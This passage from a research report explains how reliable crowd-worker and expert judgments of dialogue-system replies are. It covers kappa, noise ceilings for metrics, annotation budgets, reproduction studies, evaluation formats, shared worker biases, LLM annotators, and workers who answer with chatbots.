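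The two figures do not isolate a difference between experts and crowd workers, because two pairs of people from the same group would also contradict each other sometimes, and the two experts disagreed on half of all items. The identical rankings are also partly luck, because changing the group of annotators typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, and one pair of neighbouring models was only 0.8 points apart. The paper estimates that at least one model would change places 28% of the time with six models and 86% with ten.

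### Testing automatic metrics against workers

Researchers often check an automatic metric by correlating its scores with human judgments of the same items. Noise in the judgments limits this correlation, however good the metric is. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two limits for essay scores, and the same reasoning applies to replies. This reasoning treats a worker's score as a true score, the average over all possible workers, plus an independent error.

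1. The reliability of an average score is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the average scores.
2. The errors are independent of the true scores, so the covariance between the two kinds of score equals the variance of the true scores.
3. Dividing this covariance by both standard deviations gives a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability. No metric can do better unless it also predicts the errors.
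4. Another worker has errors too. That worker's correlation with the average is the square root of the average's reliability times the reliability of one worker.

For appropriateness in the DRESS evaluation, a perfect metric would correlate at about 0.48 with the average of three workers, and a fourth worker would correlate at 0.14. For informativeness, the figures are 0.33 and 0.07. (If a tie counts as halfway between a win and a loss, and workers declared ties regardless of the item, the limits for a perfect metric rise to 0.64 and 0.46.) A correlation of 0.30 on appropriateness would therefore understate how well a metric matches what workers in general prefer. Dividing it by the limit of 0.48 gives an estimated correlation of 0.63 with that general preference.

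A metric can therefore agree with human scores more closely than two people agree with each other. In one of Uto's simulations, which used very noisy scores from 0 to 10, two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other. The true scores reached 0.80 against the raters' average, close to the predicted limit of 0.81.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the same limit for a perfect model. It also measures human performance directly, by correlating each rater's scores with the other raters' average. This is hard when each worker completes only about 14 screens, as in the DRESS evaluation.

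If all workers make the same mistake, such as assuming that longer responses are more informative, that mistake becomes part of the "true" score. A metric that only counts words could then come close to the limit.

The limits are also much less restrictive when a metric only has to rank systems. Han and colleagues tested their measure of semantic diversity, Sem-Ent, by comparing eight combinations of models and ways of choosing words. They collected 25 judgments on each of the 28 possible pairings, so the score of each combination rested on 175 judgments. They converted the judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

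exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.81 with the diversity scores, but with only eight data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

Researchers who use an AI judge usually report how often it agrees with the majority label. In the model with two answers, a judge that always picked the answer most workers prefer would match the majority of three only 67% of the time at a kappa of 0.09. *Whose Gold?* reports that the result also depends on who provided the labels. All three AI judges it tested agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

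### Training models on the labels

Noisy labels are less of a problem for training than for testing. Uto points out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average score for each kind of text. If the errors are random, they cancel out over many examples, even when most individual labels are unreliable. A developer can then train a decent model on 10,000 items with one judgment each, but cannot use any one of those judgments to prove the model made a mistake.

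More data reduces random noise, but labeling errors may not cancel out if they reflect different standards. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as text formatting. Writing down beforehand which preference each pair was meant to express helped the researchers avoid such conflicts.

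*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares training on majority labels with training on vote shares, using four preference datasets. Some of its reward models predict a spread as well as a score for each response, so they can represent divided opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even a method designed for diverse preferences can treat one of several acceptable answers as the only target.

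Vote shares need many more workers than majority labels seem to. Three workers can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 and 100%. At a kappa of 0.09, with two equally popular answers, a share of 100% suggests a true share of only about 61%. A model trained on these raw shares will therefore learn to predict strong opinions where there are hardly any. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines how many annotators are enough, which, as its title indicates, depends on the metric. It starts with 100 annotators per item, trains models on random subsets of 3 to 100 of them, and measures how much of the full set's benefit remains.

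### Dividing a budget between items and workers

A researcher who can pay for 900 judgments has to choose between many items with few workers each and few items with many workers. The table below shows how many independent judgments the 900 are worth for a win rate, and how reliable the average on a single item is:

| Items × workers | Worth at kappa 0.09 | Reliability per item | Worth at kappa 0.6 | Reliability per item |
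|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 × 1 | 900 | 0.09 | 900 | 0.60 |
| 300 × 3 | 763 | 0.23 | 409 | 0.82 |
| 90 × 10 | 497 | 0.50 | 141 | 0.94 |
| 22 × 41 | 196 | 0.80 | 36 | 0.98 |

For a win rate, one worker per item is always best if new items cost nothing. If an additional item costs a and an additional judgment costs b, the best number of workers per item is

n = √((a / b) × (1 − κ) / κ)

If the two cost the same, this gives about three workers per item at a kappa of 0.09 and one at 0.6. When workers rarely agree, second and third opinions on the same item are nearly as informative as judgments of new items, so three workers per item was a sensible choice for the DRESS evaluation. Collecting one judgment on most items and several on a random subset is a practical compromise that still lets a researcher calculate kappa.

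Recent studies seem to give conflicting advice because they use different metrics. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a metric that counts wins worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item. Mean absolute error, which measures how far a model's scores are from people's scores, worked better with more ratings per item. Even with 1,000 items, it needed at least 25 ratings per item to show a significant difference between two models.

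Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) report in *Forest vs Tree* that for every dataset they tested, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 judgments in total, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. They wanted to account for human disagreement, and metrics that depend on the full spread of answers benefit most from more raters, so their advice doesn't apply to a simple win rate.

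The total number of judgments needed also depends on the statistical method. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resampled the same kind of data in different ways and found that, for several metrics, 500 judgments were enough under one scheme, while another required 2,500.

Researchers who want to validate an AI judge need a moderate number of both items and annotations per item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items with three annotations each. AI judges that passed its test with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, but their exact scores took more items to stabilize in datasets where people disagreed a lot. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of 89 papers whose human evaluations used a median of 100 items, with a range from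 2 to 5,400. They argue that resampling can help a study with few items per evaluator reach significant results. Resampling can estimate the uncertainty in the existing judgments, but it cannot add information to them.

A pilot study can help determine how large the full study should be. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes how to split the variation in a first study into parts due to items, raters and other causes, then calculate how many items and raters a later study needs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the lead. In its example, a pilot of 50 with a win rate of 56% implies a full study of about 731 decisive judgments. But a win rate from 50 judgments has a standard error of seven percentage points. The full study would need only about 156 decisive judgments if the true rate were 63%, but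 about 26,000 if it were 51%. It is safer to decide beforehand which lead would matter in practice and plan for that.

The paper also proves that when the difference between two systems is spread over many kinds of prompts, no way of choosing prompts does substantially better than sampling them in their natural proportions. Concentrating on the most informative prompts helps only when a few kinds account for most of the difference.

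A researcher who wants to know what particular groups think can spend more of the budget on ratings from them. Mehrotra and colleagues combined ratings from an AI model with a small number of human ratings, and collected more human ratings from groups whose opinions the model predicted badly. For politeness, people aged 50 and over gave 12.2 ratings on average instead of 9.2, and the error in that group's estimated score fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points because the other groups gave fewer ratings.

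The DRESS evaluation was small by the rule of 2.63/δ², under which detecting a 56.5% preference for appropriateness takes about 626 decisive judgments. With ties at 37%, that means about 1,000 screens with one worker per item, or $250 for each rival at the rate Han and colleagues paid. Detecting the smaller lead on informativeness would take about 2,000 screens, or $500 for each rival. They had 150 screens for each rival. If they had used all 900 screens on one rival, with a different conversation on every screen, they would have had about an 87% chance of detecting a 56.5% preference for appropriateness.

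## Whether the result holds with other workers and other methods

If every worker in a pairwise comparison picks the longer response, and each system writes the longer one on half of the items, kappa is 1. New workers with the same habit would reproduce the result exactly, but the study would have measured length instead of appropriateness or informativeness. If workers saw the responses one at a time, they would notice length less, and the result might change.

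Kappa describes agreement within one group of workers who answered one question in one format. It cannot show whether new workers would rank the systems in the same order, whether another format would, or whether the judgments measure the intended quality. Researchers have tested the first two directly, by repeating evaluations and by trying several formats on the same systems. The third is harder to test because no independent measure of appropriateness exists.

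### Repeating an evaluation with the same method

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) ran the same evaluation twice on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested five dialogue models, each with and without a persona (a made-up character described in about five sentences), making ten systems in total. Workers chatted with a system on a topic of their choice, then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "the conversation was interesting", from 0 to 100. The researchers standardised each worker's scores so that strict and generous workers counted equally.

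Each worker had six conversations, one of them with a deliberately broken system that gave random replies with some of the words replaced. The researchers kept a worker's scores only if the worker rated the broken system significantly lower than the other five. This check does not require workers to agree with one another. It also catches workers who rate everything highly, whom a check based on a good conversation would miss. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second, 139 of 248 did.

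The ten systems' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. For 82% of the pairs of systems, both runs gave the same result on whether one system was significantly better at the 5% level. Scores on six of the seven statements had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. The statement about whether it was obvious that the partner was a chatbot had a correlation of 0.65.

The overall correlation is high largely because of which systems were compared. In the first run, six systems had overall scores between 0.17 and 0.53, and the other four scored between −0.24 and −0.09. If the order within each of these groups had been shuffled at random in the second run, the correlation would still have averaged about 0.84. The seven systems in the DRESS evaluation all came from the same small model, so their ranking would be harder to repeat.

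Other judges can also give a similar ranking but different scores. Ji and colleagues mention a chatbot competition run by Amazon in which the overall scores from Amazon employees and ordinary users had a correlation of 0.93, but the employees' scores were about 20% lower.

### A second team repeats the test of four formats

Santhanam and Shaikh had compared four ways of judging replies and found the lowest agreement on the 6-point scale. Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, repeated the experiment with about 40 new people per format, whom they recruited through Prolific. The table gives the new intraclass correlations and the correlation between the average scores that the old and new groups gave to the same replies:

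| Format | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Correlation with the old scores: readability | Correlation with the old scores: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Free number, reference value from a formula | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Free number, reference value of 100 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

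Braggaar and colleagues count five of eight findings as replicated, but not the main one. This time, the 6-point scale had the highest agreement on coherence and tied for the highest on readability. The correlations between readability and coherence in the two free-number formats also fell, from 0.79 and 0.77 to 0.06 and 0.24, which casts doubt on the idea that the reference value had anchored people's scores.

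Agreement within each group did not predict agreement between the groups well. If both groups had judged by the same standards, the correlation between their average scores would have been close to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the free-number formats, this predicts a correlation of 0.84 to 0.90, well above the observed 0.39 to 0.77. Part of the gap may come from the analysis, because the original authors had apparently transformed these scores in a way the new team could not reconstruct. But the correlations for the other two formats were also lower than predicted.

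One of the replicated findings may come from a flaw in the method, which repeating the study would not correct. In both studies, people who had never judged dialogue systems agreed more than those who had, but group size distorts the comparison. The new study had only five to ten experienced people per format, compared with 32 to 35 newcomers. When the Spearman–Brown formula is used to estimate the reliability of a single person, the average is about 0.17 for the experienced people and 0.15 for the newcomers.

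### Reproductions in the ReproHum project

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) points out that an evaluation should support the same conclusions when someone repeats it, and that researchers almost never check whether it does. In ReproHum, a project run by Belz, Thomson and colleagues, partner laboratories repeat published evaluations of computer-generated text. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports 14 of these reproductions, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight more. The results below show how many pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the original study. Some experiments have results from two laboratories.

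| What people judged | Possible answers | Rankings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning (first study) | A, B | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning (second study) | A, B | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 1 to 4 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of translated summaries | Best and worst of four | 6 of 6 |
| How easy medical texts are to understand | Ranking of four | 6 of 6 |
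| Readability of questions and answers | 1 to 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Clarity of texts generated from data | 1 to 7 | 12 of 15 |
| Number of repetitions in a text | A count | 11 of 15 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 1 to 5 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Social acceptability of statements | Yes, no | 2 of 3 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | Ranking of three | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of continuations | A, B, tie | 2 of 4; 2 of 4 |
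| Overall quality of summaries | Ranking of two | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps its meaning | 0 to 100 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in definitions | Yes, no | 1 of 3 |

In total, the laboratories confirmed 116 of 154 rankings, or 75%. Eleven of the 22 reproductions confirmed every ranking. Chance alone would confirm about half of the rankings, so 75% is what one would expect if half of the published rankings were certain to recur and the other half had an even chance.

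The fluency test with a tie option is the closest to the DRESS evaluation. Participants compared a new text generator, DExperts, with four others. In the original study, they declared ties 33 to 40% of the time. At one laboratory that repeated the test, the share was only 19 to 23%, and Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser concluded in *ReproHum #0927-03* that they could not reproduce the results. At the other laboratory, the share was 28 to 32%.

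Much of this failure comes from the ties. Belz and Thomson count a result as confirmed if the most popular answer stays the same, and for two rivals the most popular answer in the original study was a tie. The results agree more closely when ties are ignored. In the original study, DExperts led two rivals, trailed one and was level with the fourth. The second laboratory found the same leader in each of the three comparisons that had one. The first laboratory reversed only one of those three, by 42% to 40%. The share of ties in the DRESS evaluation, 34 to 37%, may therefore depend on who took part, even if its order of systems does not.

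Very small groups of judges can give opposite results. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations of the fact-checking verdict for each of 40 claims. One explanation was a reference text, and models wrote the other two. These judges ranked the reference text first, and their ranking matched the original study's. Another laboratory used the same design, and its judges ranked the reference text last. Each of the three studies had only three judges.

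Belz and colleagues also looked for features shared by repeatable evaluations. They measured how much each system's score varied between studies, as a percentage of its average. Scores varied by less than 23% in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven judges. The average variation was 16% when people compared outputs and 23% when they rated outputs one at a time. Scores based on counts of errors were among the least repeatable. These patterns suggest that simple comparisons with many judges are more repeatable, but they come from only 26 experiments, which differed in many other ways.

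Rankings can remain unchanged even when scores change. In the readability test, new judges gave all three systems lower scores (the best model got 3.85 instead of 4.71), but the order stayed the same. After similar results in 2024, Belz and Thomson questioned whether agreement between annotators is the right indicator of an experiment's quality, and suggested that repeating the experiment may be a better test. Neither overview reports agreement coefficients, so it is unclear from them whether evaluations with a higher kappa are more likely to give the same results when repeated.

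### What a repeat of the DRESS evaluation would probably find

Nobody seems to have repeated the DRESS evaluation, but its results give a rough idea of what would happen. A repeat of the same size has as much sampling error as the original. If the original lead was z standard errors, and nothing else is known about the systems, the chance that the same system leads again is

Φ(z / √2)

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. DRESS beat Vanilla on appropriateness by 53 votes to 37, a lead of 1.7 standard errors, so it would lead again with a probability of about 88%. Its lead of 55 to 54 over CVAE on informativeness has only a 53% chance of recurring.

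Across all twelve comparisons, the formula predicts that DRESS would keep about nine of its leads, or 75%, the same share as in ReproHum. This prediction is probably optimistic, because researchers are more likely to publish a new model if it happened to do well. The overall leads are more likely to hold, and the formula gives them chances of 98% for appropriateness and 94% for informativeness. The true chances are somewhat lower, because the formula treats votes as independent.

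### Other evaluation formats

Smith and colleagues compared five formats for evaluating the same dialogue models. In the first, a worker chooses between two replies at every turn of a live chat. In the second, the worker reads two finished conversations and chooses between the two models. The third is the same, except that each model talks to itself. In the last two, a worker chats with a single model and rates either each reply or the whole conversation.

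The reference model was BlenderBot 3B, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Its three opponents were the same model without a minimum reply length, the 90-million-parameter version on which Han and colleagues built all their systems, and a version without training on dialogue. When workers were asked which model they would prefer in a long conversation, BlenderBot 3B had these win rates:

| Format | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
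|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two whole conversations of models with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One model, each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One model, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing at every turn worked best when one model often gave replies that made no sense in context. A person in the middle of a chat notices such a reply immediately, especially next to a sensible one. Comparing whole conversations worked best when the models differed in reply length, which becomes clearer over several turns. Ratings of whole conversations with one model were best at separating the larger and smaller models, though the differences were small. Smith and colleagues caution that three pairs of models are too few for a general rule.

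The format affected the size of the lead much more than its direction. BlenderBot 3B was ahead in 44 of the study's 45 win rates, which include results for two further questions, about which model seemed more human and which was more interesting. But on the question of which seemed more human, its win rate against the model without dialogue training was 93% when workers chose at every turn and only 54% when they compared whole conversations.

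Part of that gap comes from how wins were counted. When workers chose a response at every turn, Smith and colleagues ignored the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the model that won more of the remaining turns. Counting those turns separately lowers the 93% to 84%. Readers can therefore learn little from a win rate about how much better a system is unless they know the format and the counting method.

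The DRESS evaluation used single replies to fixed conversations, so it most resembles the method of choosing at every turn. The results of such tests can depend heavily on which turns they include. BlenderBot 3B did very badly against the smaller model on the first turn, possibly because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. A static test with many opening turns might have favoured the smaller model because of its greetings.

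When workers rate one model at a time, the scores can also depend on the day. Scores varied so much from day to day, perhaps because different workers were online, that Smith and colleagues had to test all four models simultaneously. If a researcher compares today's ratings of a new model with last month's ratings of an old one, the difference may come from a change in the workers.

### Biases that workers share

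Repeating a study with new workers cannot reveal a bias that they share with the original workers. One likely bias is a preference for longer replies. BlenderBot 3B differed from a version with shorter replies only in a rule that its replies must contain at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Workers chose BlenderBot 3B in 63 to 68% of turns, depending on the question, when they saw the replies side by side, but its effective win rate was only 52 to 65% when workers rated each model separately. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing both models together makes the difference in length more obvious.

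The workers were not necessarily biased, since a longer response can be more informative, and their written reasons often included words such as "information" and "detailed". To test whether they reward length alone, a researcher could add a sentence that repeats what the response has already said and see if workers then find it more informative. Han and colleagues could also have reported how often the longer response won, and whether DRESS still led when the two responses were about equally long.

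Workers may also answer different questions in the same way. When they chose a response at every turn, BlenderBot 3B's win rates were similar whether the question was about preference, seeming human or being interesting. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether models that did well on one quality also did well on the others, or whether workers did not distinguish between the questions. Workers distinguished between the qualities more clearly when they rated a single model with all the questions on one screen.

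Kappa can rise even if only some workers habitually click left. Suppose 20% of workers always click left, and the rest prefer system A 60% of the time on every item. If the order is random, A's win rate falls only from 60% to 58%. But if everyone who judges an item sees the same order, 68% of them choose A when it is on the left and 48% when it is on the right. Kappa rises from 0 to 0.04, the value Han and colleagues reported for informativeness. If researchers do not reshuffle the order for each worker, they can at least report the share of votes for the left-hand response.

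Automatic measures are an extreme case of reliability without validity. BLEU scores a reply by how many words and phrases it shares with a reply written by a person. It gives the same score every time it is run, so it is perfectly reliable. But in the study by Ji and colleagues, one common version had a correlation of −0.88 with the workers' scores, so it ranked the systems almost in reverse.

### Language models in place of crowd workers

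*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares crowd workers with language models. Three doctoral students in political science, who also wrote the paper, labelled texts from 14 published studies, for example by whether they were about climate security. Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers followed the same written rules. On 20 texts per study, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.33 between the models and the students, compared with 0.20 between the crowd workers and the students. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

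Language models can therefore match trained readers more closely than crowd workers do when applying written definitions. The exact figures apply only to this sample, because half of the 20 texts were those on which the models had disagreed most. The students were also an imperfect standard, since their alpha with one another ranged from −0.02 to 0.87 on the full set of 100 texts per study.

Preference judgments are different because they are meant to show what people like, and no set of rules determines that. If 60% of people prefer reply A on every item, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time, but a model that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The model looks like a better judge than any human, even though its choices give A a win rate of 100% when the correct figure is 60%.

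Asking the same model several times does not solve this. Over ten runs, one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, changed its label at least once on only 1% of the texts the students agreed on and 2% of the texts they disagreed on. Three copies of it would have a kappa close to 1 but would provide little more information than one copy.

In one example from the study, agreement among workers also rose more than their agreement with the standard. For one of the 14 tasks, the researchers wrote clearer rules with more examples. Agreement between two crowd workers rose from about 58% to 71%, and their alpha from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between these two gains is uncertain, because each group had about a dozen workers and there were 20 texts. Still, a researcher who looked only at alpha would probably overestimate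 how much the new rules improved the labels.

Belz and colleagues use language models in a more limited role, as a check when a reproduction contradicts the original study. The check is most convincing when the question has a right answer, such as whether a scientific definition contains factual errors. In the original study of that question, two people found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the texts from three systems. Two new people found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. The language models' figures were 25%, 35% and 85%, which supports the original ranking. Belz and colleagues note that the new judges may have been an unusual pair.

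For overall quality, the same kind of check gives much weaker evidence. Two laboratories had disagreed about which of two summarisation systems was better. The language models ranked the systems in the same order as the original study, but the average ranks were almost equal, at 1.33 and 1.35.

### Workers who answer with AI tools

A crowd worker can paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer. If several workers use the same chatbot, agreement rises and the study looks more reliable, even though its result can move away from what people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer system A on every item, which gives a kappa of 0. If 30% of the workers submit answers from a chatbot that picks A on half of the items and B on the others, kappa rises to 0.09 and A's win rate falls from 60% to 57%. If half of the workers do this, kappa reaches 0.25 and the win rate falls to 55%.

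The usual checks on workers do little to detect those who use a chatbot. A chatbot will nearly always pass the control items that a guessing worker may fail. It can also write a plausible reason for its choice, so a required explanation no longer proves that a person read the replies. Excluding workers who disagree with the others is worse, because it tends to keep those who use the same chatbot.

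*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that in June 2026 researchers disabled copying and pasting, screened for bots, excluded anyone who took longer than 48 minutes, and looked for workers with identical answers, finding none. They also repeated the analysis without three people who gave the same answer to all 20 texts, and then without six more whom an automatic test flagged as possible bots. The results they could recalculate hardly changed. These checks make widespread automation less likely, but they cannot detect someone who reads the text aloud to a chatbot on a phone.

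If a group of workers shares a chatbot's odd choices on items that divide everyone else, they may be using it to answer. Overall agreement with popular chatbots is weaker evidence, since careful people and good models often agree. Researchers could also invite some workers to a supervised session and see whether their preferences differ from those of people working at home.

AI-assisted answers are especially harmful when researchers use crowd workers to test an AI judge, which Mei and colleagues describe as an increasingly common purpose of human evaluation. If the workers consulted a model similar to the judge, the judge will appear to match human preferences because it is partly being compared with a similar model. The DRESS evaluation dates from 2022, before AI chatbots were in wide use, so chatbot use probably had little effect on its kappas. A higher kappa in a new study could be partly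 due to workers using chatbots.
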